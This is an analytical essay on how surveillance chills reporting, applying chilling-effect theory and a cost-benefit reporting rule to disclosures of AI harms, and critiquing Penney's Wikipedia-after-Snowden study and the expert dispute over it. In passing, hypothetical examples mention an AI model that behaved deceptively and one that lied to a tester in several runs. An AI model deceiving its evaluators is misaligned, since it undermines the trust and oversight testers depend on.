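# Surveillance, Self-Censorship and the Reporting of AI Harms

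## What is a chilling effect, and what would one on AI safety reports look like?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful conduct because they fear that others will watch, punish or judge them for it. The phrase comes from American free-speech law, where judges worried about vague statutes that frighten people out of saying things they have a right to say. Lawyers, social scientists and journalists have since extended it to surveillance, especially after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). A chilling effect usually appears as self-censorship, in which people hold back or change what they read, say or report without being ordered to.

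People who notice unsafe behaviour in an AI system might be deterred from reporting it in the same way. A user might get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, a researcher might find a way around a model's safeguards, or an engineer might think her employer skipped a safety test. Each could report the problem, but knows that some company keeps records that might identify them as the source. Theories of chilling effects developed around libel suits, loyalty oaths, Army files and web traffic, so applying them to AI is an inference from other settings.

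### From vague laws to Army files

*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces the term to a 1951 law review article by Paul Freund, and its prominence to Supreme Court decisions of the late 1950s and 1960s. The classic statement is Justice Brennan's opinion in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. Brennan argued that if critics of officials had to guarantee the truth of every factual claim, they would hold back even true ones, because they would doubt whether they could prove them in court or afford to try. A tester who believes that a model behaved deceptively, but has only a few odd transcripts as evidence, has much the same reason to stay silent.

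Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, based a theory of the chilling effect on the fact that legal systems make mistakes. A speaker who is quite sure that her conduct is lawful must still, if she is rational, consider the chance that a court will find otherwise, and the cost of defending herself even if she wins. Schauer distinguished this from benign deterrence, which stops conduct the law is intended to stop. In this sense, a rule has a chilling effect if it deters someone from making a lawful complaint about an AI system to a regulator, but not if it deters her from leaking a model's weights. People often cannot tell whether a particular disclosure would be lawful. An engineer who doesn't know whether her confidentiality agreement covers the facts she wants to report faces the uncertainty that Schauer described.

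In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether surveillance alone can produce a legally recognised chill. After the Detroit disorders of 1967, the Army built a system for collecting information on civilian political activity that might lead to unrest. Most of the information came from newspapers and other publications, and some came from agents who attended public meetings and noted who spoke. The Army stored it on a computer at Fort Holabird in Maryland. The plaintiffs complained of no specific act against them, but argued that the system's existence was enough to inhibit them. The Court ruled against them by five votes to four, holding that a subjective chill was "not an adequate substitute for a claim of specific present objective harm" or of a specific future threat. The majority pointed out that earlier chill cases had all involved some rule, prohibition or compulsion,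 not just the knowledge that an agency was watching.

That ruling concerns who may sue and leaves open whether anyone actually went quiet, but two remarks in the record by the plaintiffs' lawyer bear on the second question. Pressed to say what his clients were afraid of, he first described the Army arriving at some future disorder with a list of troublemakers and rounding them up. Later he said instead that nobody knew what the Army had in mind, and "that is precisely what causes the chill". He also conceded that his own clients were not cowed, and said they stood in for millions of Americans less courageous than themselves. The majority held this against them, and it may have been right to as a matter of law. As evidence, though, the concession points to a persistent problem in this field, which is that the people who come forward to describe a chill, such as an AI employee who tells a newspaper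 about a culture of silence, are the ones it affected least.

European judges have been more receptive to the idea of a chilling effect. A factsheet from Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) quotes the European Court of Human Rights, in a case against Turkey, expressing concern at "the very possibility of interference", whether by the authorities or by private parties. Private parties are the more pressing worry for AI. Youn (2013) discusses private action but still defines a First Amendment chill as something that a governmental action sets off. When a company logs the use of its own product or punishes its own engineer, there may be no governmental action, and American constitutional doctrine offers little help. The behavioural idea still applies, because people can fear a manager as well as a prosecutor.

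### Why people go quiet

Schauer attributes chilling effects to fear of a legal sanction. In the 2000s, the legal scholar Daniel Solove extended this account to include harms to privacy, such as embarrassing disclosures or being put on a watch list. In both versions people weigh a risk before they act, and Schauer himself called chilling-effect theory "just a branch of decision theory".

Penney thinks this is mostly wrong. He cites a large experimental literature in which people don't weigh costs and benefits the way deterrence theory assumes, and often don't know what the law is. He also cites his earlier study, *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), which found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the Snowden disclosures. Reading those articles was legal, so fear of legal punishment could hardly explain the drop.

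Penney's alternative explanation for chilling effects is conformity. People who are unsure how to act, or who feel watched, do what they believe others would do in their place. The idea goes back to an experiment by Muzafer Sherif in the 1930s. He sat people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary and only appeared to move, so there was no right answer to find, and people judging alone gave widely varying estimates. When they answered aloud in groups of three, their estimates converged, and they kept to the group's figure when Sherif later tested them alone again. *The Conforming Effect* (2015), by Kaminski and Witnov, had already applied social psychology to surveillance law. Penney adds the claim that conformity is central to chilling effects, and that legal and privacy harms are secondary.

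Uncertainty about the rules is part of both explanations, though it is sometimes treated as a third. In Schauer's account it increases the risk, and in Penney's it leads people to look for a norm to follow. The lawyer in *Laird* drew on both ideas in the same hearing.

The choice between these accounts matters because they point to different remedies. If engineers keep quiet for fear of dismissal, credible protection against dismissal should lead to more reports. If they are unsure what they may disclose, a clear written rule might be enough. If they are copying their colleagues, neither will help much until they see colleagues report. Conformity can also increase reporting. In a laboratory where everyone believes that good engineers raise alarms, feeling watched ought to produce more reports, which a theory based on fear alone would not predict.

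Penney's case against deterrence is weaker for reporting than for reading. Much of the research he relies on is about whether criminal penalties stop would-be offenders, who may act on impulse and know little of the law. An engineer who spends three weeks deciding whether to contact a regulator, perhaps with a lawyer's help, is more likely to weigh the risks and benefits than someone choosing an encyclopedia article. Penney also accepts that personal threats can deter people. He argues that the effect is larger the more individualised the threat is, and the displeasure of one's own manager is a highly individualised threat.

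All of this is hard to test. Schauer conceded, as Penney recalls, that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Nobody can observe what a silent person would have said, and if her own word were enough, anyone could establish a chilling effect just by claiming one.

### Acts, responses and people

Surveillance might chill at least four acts, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others. Reading leaves a trace, but the reader writes nothing and accuses nobody. Asking a chatbot reveals more, because the question is in the user's own words and may include her reasons for asking. People who speak publicly usually attach their names to their opinions and can't control who hears them. Unlike the other three, a report of harm goes to a particular recipient who must act on it before it achieves anything, and it often accuses someone with power over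 the reporter. A reader who avoids an article on dirty bombs loses a little knowledge, but when an engineer keeps a failed safety test to herself, most of the loss falls on other people.

Penney argues that a chill more often produces conforming speech or conduct than outright self-censorship. Helen Norton makes a similar point in the abstract of *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), reprinted on LexBlog, where she writes that fearful speakers often express themselves less, or differently. A chill on reports of AI harms can therefore take two forms, with separate consequences. One is withholding, which means not reporting a problem one has seen. The other is distortion, which means reporting it but softening, omitting, exaggerating or rewording facts because of who will read the report. For example, a frightened evaluator might write "occasional inconsistencies" where her notes have "lied to the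 tester in nine runs out of forty".

A reporter who does not trust the first channel can also reroute the report, taking it to a different recipient such as a regulator or a journalist. Penney mentions a similar response, in which people redirect themselves towards some more acceptable activity, but a rerouted report may be far less acceptable to the company than the original would have been. The company cannot tell a rerouted report from a withheld one until the new recipient contacts it.

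Three groups of people can see AI systems misbehave. AI users are the largest group and know the least about how the systems work. Outside testers, who probe models for faults but are not employees of the developer, include academics, independent security researchers and evaluators under contract. AI company staff see the most, including training results and internal arguments that the public never sees.

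Who can watch a reporter depends on whether they are a user, a tester or a member of staff. A user's conversations normally pass through the provider's servers, where automated filters or human reviewers may examine them. An employer or school that supplies the account may also have access, and courts or police may demand the records. Testers often work in view of the company they are testing, which may also be the one that receives their report. It may be able to see their queries, close their accounts and, where a contract allows it, delay publication. Staff may leave the most records, in work messages, document access logs and company laptops. Even without these, colleagues may be able to work out who wrote a complaint about a meeting that only four people attended. How much of this material anyone looks at will vary by company, but the chilling effect depends on how much people believe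 someone looks at.

### A rule for deciding whether to report

A simple inequality ties these threads together. A person reports when

a·V > r·L + k

Here, a is the chance that the report changes something, and V is the value of that change to the reporter. On the other side, r is the chance that someone identifies and punishes her, L is what she loses if that happens, and k is the effort and social discomfort of reporting at all. All five are her own estimates, which may be badly wrong.

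Suppose V = 100, a = 0.2, r = 0.1, L = 100 and k = 5. The left side is 20 and the right side 15, so she reports. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. With V, L and k held fixed, small changes in the two probabilities are enough to reverse the outcome:

| Situation | a | r | a·V | r·L + k | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 15 | Reports |
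| Punishment more likely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 25 | Silent |
| Change less likely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 15 | Silent |
| Both at once | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 25 | Silent |
| No risk, almost no hope | 0.04 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Silent |

Fear corresponds to a high r or L, while futility, the belief that a report will change nothing, corresponds to a low a. An outside observer can't tell them apart, because in either case no report arrives.

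Surveillance mainly affects r, which is the chance that someone traces the report multiplied by the chance that punishment follows if they do. Suppose the engineer in the starting case thinks she has a 50% chance of being traced and a 20% chance of being punished if she is, so r = 0.1. The company then starts logging who opens which test results, and she concludes that tracing is certain. Her r doubles to 0.2 and she keeps quiet, even though her managers are no more likely than before to punish someone they have traced.

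The same arithmetic applies to the other responses. With r at 0.2 a candid report isn't worth sending, but she might remove the details that identify her. If that brings r back to 0.1 but weakens the report so that a drops to 0.16, the comparison is 16 against 15 and she sends the vaguer version. She might also consider a regulator. If she thinks a regulator is twice as likely to act (a = 0.4), then even with r still at 0.2 and a heavier loss of L = 150, the comparison is 40 against 35 and she reports to the regulator instead.

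Schauer would recognise the inequality, but Penney would object that people rarely calculate like this. His objection has force, and the rule is better used to sort causes than to describe how people think. Conformity fits somewhat awkwardly, as a k that is large where colleagues disapprove of complaints and small or even negative where they expect them. Duty fits in the same way, since somebody who would feel ashamed to stay silent has a negative k and may report even with no hope of success.

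The "both at once" row matters to anyone designing a reporting channel. Suppose that company brings in strong protections and r falls from 0.2 back to 0.1. The comparison is now 10 against 15, and the engineer still says nothing. If the company had instead left r at 0.2 and persuaded her that reports get results, raising a to 0.2, the comparison would have been 20 against 25, and she would still have stayed silent. Either reform alone would look like a failure, and a manager counting reports might well conclude that it had addressed the wrong cause.

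## What happened to Wikipedia reading after the Snowden disclosures?

Websites count how often people open each page, so it is easier to study what people read than what they refrain from saying. Penney's 2016 study used these counts to test whether people read less about terrorism on Wikipedia after learning of the NSA's surveillance. Earlier researchers usually had to ask people in surveys what they would have said or done without the threat, as Penney recalled in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). Such answers are unreliable, because people tend to express more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows.

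### The articles and the survey

The first newspaper stories based on Snowden's documents appeared on 6 June 2013. Governments defended the surveillance as a way to stop terrorists, so Penney reasoned that nervous readers would avoid articles about terrorism. Following an earlier study of Google searches, he used a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security monitors on social media. He looked for an English Wikipedia article matching each keyword in the list's "terrorism" category, and dropped a few keywords such as "target", which matched too many articles, and "homegrown", which matched none.

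This left 48 articles. Some are predictable, such as those on dirty bombs, car bombs and Al-Qaeda, but others cover Nigeria, pirates and recruitment. Penney only needed a set of topics that somebody else had already linked to terrorism, and he didn't assume that readers knew about the list.

He then added up the views of all 48 articles for each of the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million views in total. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's volunteer-produced newspaper, The Signpost, points out that the counts cover only desktop views, which mobile views were gradually replacing.

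To check whether the topics were sensitive, Penney recruited 415 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They rated the topics from 1 to 5 on four questions. The average ratings were 1.95 for how likely they were to get into trouble if the government found out they had read about a topic, 2.01 for how privacy-sensitive the topic was, and 2.00 for how likely they were to delete their browser history afterwards. The average was higher, at 2.62, for how likely they would be to avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, but this was still below the midpoint of 3.

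Only seven of the 48 topics scored above 3 for avoidance, and all seven were weapons, explosives or methods of attack. Scores ranged from 2.07 for Nigeria to 3.46 for improvised explosive devices. Penney took the higher score for avoidance than for the other questions as a sign that awareness of surveillance might put people off. That is a fair reading of the difference between the questions, but the typical respondent still didn't expect to avoid most of these topics.

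A low average does not rule out a large fall in traffic, though. If a quarter of respondents had answered 5 and the rest had averaged about 1.8, the mean would still have been 2.62. Penney reports only averages, so readers can't tell whether the respondents included a fearful minority. He also acknowledges that they were not a sample of Wikipedia's readers.

### How the model works

The simplest test is to compare average monthly views before and after the June 2013 disclosures. The average for the 48 articles fell from 2,775,709 to 2,249,095. Penney calls this a fall of about 19.5%, although these two means give 19.0%. As he points out, this comparison can't separate the effect of the disclosures from a decline that had already begun.

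He therefore used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a measure before and after a dated event. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) recommends this design for interventions that began at a clearly defined time. The Snowden stories fit that description fairly well, although new revelations continued for months. *The Chilling Effects of Dobbs* (Penney, Citron and Shore Ingber, 2025) later took a similar approach to the Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, and found that views of Wikipedia articles on period-tracking apps fell.

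The usual way to analyse such a series is segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after it. Penney took his equation from the health economist Lagarde, in *Assessing the impact of a policy change with routine longitudinal data*. In slightly expanded notation it is

views = b₀ + b₁·t + b₂·D + b₃·(t − T)·D + error

Here t is the number of the month, T is the month of the break, and D is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The four coefficients have these meanings:

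- b₀ is the level at the start of the study, or roughly how many views a month the articles had at the beginning of 2012.
- b₁ is the trend before the break, in views gained or lost each month.
- b₂ is the immediate change in level at the break.
- b₃ is the change in trend. The new trend is b₁ + b₃, so a negative b₃ can mean either slower growth or an actual decline.

To estimate the event's effect, the researcher extends the earlier trend past the event and treats it as what would have happened otherwise. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) write in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* that this works only if the researcher has modelled the earlier trend correctly. Penney had just 17 months of data from which to estimate that trend.

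Lopez Bernal and colleagues also say it is essential to propose in advance what form the impact should take, which researchers often fail to do. Penney hypothesised that views would fall. He expected the trend to change as well if the chilling effect was lasting, but a sudden drop with no change in trend would also have supported his hypothesis.

### A sudden drop, and then perhaps a decline

With all 48 articles in the model, views fell by 995,085 at the June 2013 break, about a third of the May total. The drop was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Views had been rising by about 47,000 a month before the break, and the fitted line rises by about 11,500 a month after it, but this change in trend was not significant.

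Views were far higher in November 2012 and July 2014 than in the other thirty months. Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza in both months, and people rushed to read the article on Hamas. It had 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, compared with an average of about 72,000 in the other months. A standard check for data points with too much influence on a regression flagged both months. Penney removed the Hamas article and ran the model again on the remaining 47 articles.

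The second spike affected its trend line more because it came in July 2014, the second-last month of the study. An extra 1.15 million views at that point adds roughly 25,000 a month to the slope of the later line, which covers only the last fifteen months. The 2012 spike was near the middle of its own segment, so it tilted the earlier line much less.

When the Hamas article is excluded, the immediate drop shrinks to 693,617 views, or 24% of the May 2013 total. Views had been rising by 41,421 a month before the disclosures but fell by 26,092 a month afterwards, and this change in trend is statistically significant. Penney therefore revised the conclusion from a one-off drop to a long-term and "possibly even permanent" decline.

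Removing the article was reasonable, since the war plainly explains the spikes, and Penney reports the results both ways. The sudden drop is the more secure finding because it appears in both versions, while the lasting decline depends on leaving out one of the 48 articles. Penney offers two possible explanations for the surge but had no data to distinguish between them. Interest in the war may have overcome readers' caution, or the war may have brought in people who rarely used Wikipedia and worried less about surveillance.

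The size of the lasting effect also depends on the old trend. Six months after the break, the 47-article model puts monthly views below that trend by

693,617 + 6 × 67,513 = 1,098,695

Monthly views of the articles had been rising by 41,421 each month and then began falling by 26,092 each month, a change in trend of 67,513. The modeled total is about 2.2 million views a month, compared with about 3.3 million if the earlier trend had continued.

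The 3.3 million is a projection from the old trend, however, and about 249,000 of the gap is predicted growth that did not occur. If interest in these articles would have levelled off in mid-2013 anyway, that growth should not be counted as a loss, and the gap is nearer 850,000. Predicted growth makes up a larger share of the gap over time. By August 2014, it accounts for about 580,000 of a gap of 1.6 million.

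### Did other articles fall too?

Penney ran the same model on all English Wikipedia traffic, which fell by 15% at the break, compared with 24% for the terrorism articles. Total traffic then kept growing, with no significant change in trend. He argued that even if some general cause explained the whole 15%, about ten percentage points of the drop in the terrorism articles would remain. This subtraction is rough because the total covers all platforms, while the article counts cover only desktop views.

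For a closer comparison, he kept the 30 terrorism articles that survey respondents had rated most sensitive, leaving out ammonium nitrate because one extreme month distorted the results. He set them against three other groups. Two came from other categories in the same Homeland Security list: domestic security (such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the Coast Guard) and infrastructure (such as bridges and airports). The third contained the most-read articles of 2012 to 2014, including *Breaking Bad* and the 2014 World Cup. He expected these groups to show little or no effect if fear of surveillance was the cause.

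| Articles | Immediate change | Share of May 2013 views | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −995,085* | 34% | +47,038 | +11,521 |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | −693,617* | 24% | +41,421 | −26,092* |
| 30 most sensitive on terrorism | −225,867* | 26% | +26,130 | −12,030* |
| 23 on domestic security | −90,921* | 19% | +3,090 | −3,932 |
| 34 on infrastructure | −12,721 | 2% | −11,080 | −8,648 |
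| 26 most popular | −1,716,643 | 7% | −48,458 | +128,867 |
| All English Wikipedia | −1,536 million* | 15% | +114 million | +67 million |

An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level. In the last column, it marks a significant difference between the two trends. The shares are calculated using either actual or fitted views for May 2013.

Views of the 30 sensitive articles fell sharply after the disclosures and then kept declining. Penney writes that the articles lost 38,160 views a month after the break, but that figure is the change in the monthly trend. The new trend was a loss of about 12,030 views a month. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues note in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* that users of segmented regression models occasionally misinterpret the coefficients, whose meaning depends on how the equation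 is written.

A chilling effect should be strongest for the most sensitive topics, but the evidence for that pattern is weak. The Citizen Lab, Penney's own institute, emphasised in its announcement that traffic fell further for especially sensitive topics. However, the difference is 26% against 24%, and the cut-off for "sensitive" was a combined rating of only 2 out of 5, low enough to include the article on recruitment.

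The clearest contrast is with the infrastructure articles, which had been losing readers since the start of 2012 and kept losing them at much the same rate, with hardly any sudden change in June 2013. The popular articles are less informative because their traffic varied so much from month to month that the model did not fit it.

The results for the domestic security articles are harder to interpret. Penney first used 25 of these articles and found no significant drop, but again the model fitted badly. He then removed the articles on the United Nations and the FBI, which had months with extreme values. Views of the remaining 23 fell by 90,921, or about 19%. He writes that this drop was not statistically significant, but the p-value in his table is 0.010, which is significant by the standard he uses elsewhere. As he argues, most of the drop could still reflect the 15% fall across the whole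 site.

Penney also reran the comparison with a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, which can make ordinary regression results look more certain than they are. The drop in the 30 terrorism articles changed little, from 225,867 to 219,626. The security group no longer showed a significant drop. Its estimated change was 28,516 views, with a p-value of 0.508, which the text calls a 7% fall but the table prints without a minus sign, as a rise. Such instability is common. When Turner and colleagues reanalysed 190 published series with six methods, pairs of methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4 to 25% of cases, depending on the pair. The terrorism result held under both of Penney's methods, which supports his case, but the security group's result is too unstable to show much about what would have happened without Snowden.

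That group may also not have been a fair comparison. Penney left out the article on the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives in case the word "explosives" worried readers, yet he kept the article on espionage. His survey covered only the terrorism topics, so he had no ratings to show that readers felt safe viewing the comparison articles. If some readers avoided those too, the comparison would understate the chilling effect.

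Reuters' *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* (2016) gave the public a single figure for the fall, "nearly 30 per cent", as the Citizen Lab did. The published article gives several estimates of the immediate drop in traffic to terrorism articles, ranging from 24% to 34% before adjusting for the fall in Wikipedia traffic as a whole.

### What the counts record

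All these figures count page loads, so someone who opens an article four times adds four. A fall of a quarter could mean that one reader in four stayed away, or that everyone came back less often. The data do not show which country a reader was in, or whether people who avoided Wikipedia read the same material elsewhere.

Page loads also do not record motives. Penney inferred fear of surveillance from when traffic fell, the choice of topics and the contrast with other articles. He asked only the survey respondents about their feelings. The study did not examine the reporting of wrongdoing. It measured encyclopedia reading, years before AI chatbots came into wide use, and does not estimate how many users, testers or engineers would keep a safety problem to themselves.

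## How well does the Wikipedia finding hold up?

Two experts argued over Penney's result in *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA*, a lawsuit about Upstream, the NSA programme that collects communications from the internet's main cables. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, had to show that Upstream injured it, and losing readers who feared surveillance might have counted as an injury. Penney, who was unpaid, presented the study for the foundation in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018). The Justice Department hired Alan Salzberg, a statistician who runs a consulting firm, at $560 an hour. Salzberg called Penney's model "deeply flawed" in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019). Penney answered three weeks later in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), and Salzberg responded two weeks after that in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019).

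Both men had a stake in the dispute. Penney was defending his own doctoral research, and Salzberg was working for the defendant. Salzberg offered no alternative model, but he had Penney's data, and the regression output that both men filed allows some checks that neither of them made.

Salzberg found that the articles on recruitment and fundamentalism had identical view counts in 30 of the 32 months. This was almost certainly a copying error. Leaving one of them out reduces the drop for the full set of articles only slightly, from 995,085 views to 985,297.

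### When did the fall begin?

Salzberg looked up the busiest month for each of the 48 terrorism articles. Seventeen peaked in 2012, 18 between January and April 2013, two in May and 11 later. He argued that the June disclosures could not have caused the declines that followed the 35 peaks before May.

This argument is weak because an article can fall back from a burst of interest in 2012 and then lose more readers in June 2013. Penney replied that his model requires only a drop below the earlier trend, not a peak in May 2013. If the peaks had fallen at random across the 32 months, only one or two would have landed in that month, and about 25 would have come before June 2013. The actual number before June was 37, which suggests that interest was lower in the later period but doesn't show when it fell.

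The combined total is harder for Penney to explain. Views of the 47 articles without Hamas peaked in April 2013 and fell by 294,820, or 9%, in May. Salzberg objected that this fall came before its supposed cause. Penney replied that the later fall was much bigger: 772,218 views, or 27%, between May and July. The old trend supports him, because May's total was only about 3% below the fitted line, while July's was 31% below the same line extended.

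Salzberg also ran a placebo date test, which repeats an analysis with the break moved to a date before the supposed cause. He moved it from June to May and then to April.

| Articles | Assumed break | Immediate change in monthly views | Change in monthly trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | June 2013 | −693,617* | −67,513* |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | May 2013 | −502,574* | −83,107* |
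| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | April 2013 | −195,022 | −91,065* |
| 31 most sensitive | June 2013 | −253,557* | −41,554* |
| 31 most sensitive | May 2013 | −135,552 | −47,071* |
| 31 most sensitive | April 2013 | +85,936 | −47,183* |

An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The objection holds for the change in trend, which is significant at all three dates and slightly larger at the two wrong ones. The model therefore can't link the long decline to Snowden. But the immediate drop shrinks as the break is moved earlier and is no longer significant when the break is set in April, as one would expect if views really fell after May.

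Moving the break to May is a weak placebo test, though, because it reclassifies only one of the 32 data points, and a real drop in June would still show up. A stricter test would put the break in June 2012 and use only data from before the leaks. A drop there would have indicated a summer effect or a general weakness in the method, but neither expert reported such a test.

### Boston and the summer holidays

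On 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon. Salzberg pointed out that monthly views of the article "Jihad" jumped that spring from below 100,000 to above 200,000, and that "Ammonium nitrate" had a similar surge, with 138,363 views in April compared with an average of 49,316 in March and May. A surge so late in the earlier period raises the end of its trend line, which makes views in the following months look lower by comparison.

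Salzberg first wrote that the bombs reportedly contained ammonium nitrate, then conceded that they did not, although some news stories had raised the possibility. Two days after the bombing, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas. That is a more obvious reason to look up the chemical, but neither expert mentioned it. The statistical problem is the same whichever event drew the readers.

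By Penney's own figures, leaving out these two articles cuts the estimated drop for the 23 most sensitive articles from 224,931 views to 134,792, or by 40%. As a share of the views that the old trend predicted for June, the drop changes less, from 31% to 25%, and it remains significant. Other articles, such as those on car bombs and improvised explosive devices, also had more readers in April. But removing April 2013 from the totals for all 47 articles reduces the drop only from 693,617 to about 637,000, or by 8%. The events of April therefore inflated Penney's estimate, but there is still a drop without them.

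Summer holidays could also have produced a false drop, because June, July and August make up six of the 15 months after the break but only three of the 17 before it. Salzberg ranked each article's months from least to most viewed and found significantly lower ranks in summer. He also quoted testimony from Wikimedia's representative, James Alexander, that readership has "a bit of a dip during the summer" because students are away.

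Penney saw "no basis to expect large seasonal effects" and said his study was long enough to account for them. It was long enough to estimate them, but his model had no seasonal term. Salzberg's test is also flawed, because two-thirds of the summer months came after the leaks. If Snowden's leaks had driven readers away, summer traffic would have looked low even without a seasonal effect.

The objection matters less than the number of summer months suggests. If the 47 articles lost 300,000 views in every summer month, about a tenth of their total for May 2013, Penney's equation would produce a false drop of about 100,000 views, a seventh of his estimate. The summer dip would have to be about two million views a month, most of the articles' traffic, to produce the whole drop. Also, the lowest month in the series was January 2014, when students were not on summer holiday.

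### Did the right articles fall?

Salzberg argued that adding the articles together hid large differences between them. None of the four most viewed articles, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, followed the predicted pattern of a steady rise, a sudden drop in June and a steady decline. Penney replied that most interrupted time series studies use aggregated data because it reduces noise. He added that survey respondents had rated those four articles among the least sensitive, from 1.71 to 1.85 out of 5. He said the four rated most sensitive (improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate) did fit his hypothesis, although Salzberg noted that they too had peaked in April.

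Salzberg's statistical case against aggregation is unconvincing. When he ran the model on 1,504 separate article-months, the drop was no longer significant (p = 0.077). But he did not account for some articles always having far more readers than others, and these permanent differences make up 93% of the variation his model left unexplained. Giving each article its own baseline, a standard step with data of this kind, would have removed most of the noise that made the drop look insignificant.

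If the country articles are a poor test of fear, as Penney's defence implies, they shouldn't dominate the headline figure, but they do. The 31 most sensitive articles account for only about a third of the views expected in June 2013 from the earlier trend. Subtracting their results from those for all 47 shows that the 16 least sensitive articles lost 440,060 views at the break, or 21% of the expected level, compared with 26% for the 31 most sensitive.

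The difference is about four percentage points, and the standard error on the 26% figure alone is nearly seven. Some readers may have avoided the articles on Iran and Pakistan as well, which would narrow the gap. Still, if readers were avoiding sensitive topics, there should be a clear difference between the groups, and these data don't show one.

Salzberg also rejected the comparison groups because their trends before June 2013 differed from that of the terrorism articles. Views of the terrorism articles had been rising, while views of the infrastructure articles had been falling and views of the security and popular articles had shown no significant trend. The popular group included "Deaths in 2012", which had about two million views a month in 2012 and almost none afterwards. Penney answered that identical comparison groups are often unavailable and that, according to textbooks, a different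 but related group is acceptable. This justifies using such groups, but they remain weak evidence of how views of the terrorism articles would have changed without Snowden's disclosures.

The most damaging comparison is with English Wikipedia as a whole. In June 2013, its desktop traffic fell 16% below the predicted level, and the traffic, which had been growing, began to decline slightly. Both changes were significant. In his reply, Penney listed this traffic among his comparison groups and wrote that none of them showed the same effects as the terrorism articles, but the results in his opening declaration contradict that claim.

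His opening declaration had dealt with the loss of site traffic more carefully. He repeated the subtraction from his published article, this time using desktop traffic, and found a drop of seven percentage points for the 47 articles and ten for the 31. He also controlled for site traffic in the regression, which reduced the drop in the 47 articles to 585,916 views but left it significant. Seven to ten points is easier to defend than the original 23 and 26. But it still doesn't measure fear, because neither expert explained why the whole site lost traffic, and the cause may not have affected every article equally.

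### What cross-validation can settle

In response to the placebo dates, Penney used leave-one-out cross-validation to compare breaks in March, April, May and June. This method fits the model to 31 of the 32 months, predicts the remaining month, and repeats the process for each month. The break date with the smallest prediction errors fits best. For total views of the 23 most sensitive articles, the typical error was 89,506 views with a June break, 100,293 with May, 108,143 with April and 105,572 with March.

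Penney reported that June was superior in 46 of 48 tests, and that the other two, which compared June with May using median views, were close. Salzberg showed that this count was inflated. Penney had tested total views and average views separately, but the average is the total divided by the number of articles, so both tests must give the same answer. Without the duplicates there are 32 models. Eight of those are the June models, which leaves 24 comparisons, and June was superior in 22 of them. The sets of articles also overlap heavily, so these 22 results are not independent.

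Salzberg added that leaving out single months is unsuitable for a time series, because autocorrelation means the omitted month isn't really independent of the rest. June is probably still the best of the four dates, since the shrinking drops in the placebo test also support it.

Cross-validation can't show that Snowden's revelations caused the June break, because nothing in Penney's equation connects the two. Someone who thought that a change in search engines had cut Wikipedia's traffic that month would use the same equation and get the same errors. All four of Penney's models also allow only one break and no other influences, so comparing them can't show whether a model that included seasons, news events or site traffic would do better.

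### Did the readers come back?

Salzberg downloaded page-view counts for July 2015 to November 2018. In many of those months, the articles averaged 60,000 to 70,000 views each, about the same as in the peak months before the leaks. Penney objected that the newer counts, unlike the older ones, included views from mobile phones. Including them added more than 100,000 views to the Hamas article's count for May 2018.

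Salzberg then scaled up the older counts using the site-wide mobile share of traffic. After this adjustment, views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above the levels of 2012 to 2014, and they declined somewhat in mid-2017. He admitted that this rough adjustment was "undoubtably inaccurate". The later peaks also coincided with major terrorist attacks in the United States and Europe, so a surge of interest could have hidden some continuing avoidance. His figures are a good reason to doubt that the decline was permanent, but they aren't evidence against a temporary chill, since readers who were nervous in 2013 might have relaxed by 2015.

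The growth of mobile reading also affects the original study. Mobile devices accounted for about 12% of Wikipedia's traffic in January 2012 and 32% in August 2014. If total reading had stayed constant, desktop views would have fallen by 23% over that period. This gradual shift can't explain a sudden drop, but it can distort the trend that follows.

Counting mobile views weakens the finding for Wikipedia as a whole. Desktop views were growing by 71 million a month before the break and falling by 20 million a month after it, a statistically significant change. With mobile views included, growth only slowed, from 114 million to 67 million a month, and the change was not significant. The apparent long-term decline in views of the terrorism articles might weaken in the same way, but Penney's data can't be used to check this because his source counted only desktop views of individual articles.

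Public interest may also have moved to newer subjects. Penney's keywords came from a 2011 government list with no entry for Syria or the Islamic State. Since July 2015, the Wikipedia article on Syria had averaged nearly 300,000 views a month, and the one on the Islamic State more than 600,000. Penney replied that adding topics with hindsight would have biased the selection, and that Salzberg had no evidence that the old keywords were out of date. Penney was right not to choose articles by their later popularity. However, traffic to a fixed list of articles can't show whether people stopped reading about terrorism or started reading about a different terrorist group.

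### How the case ended

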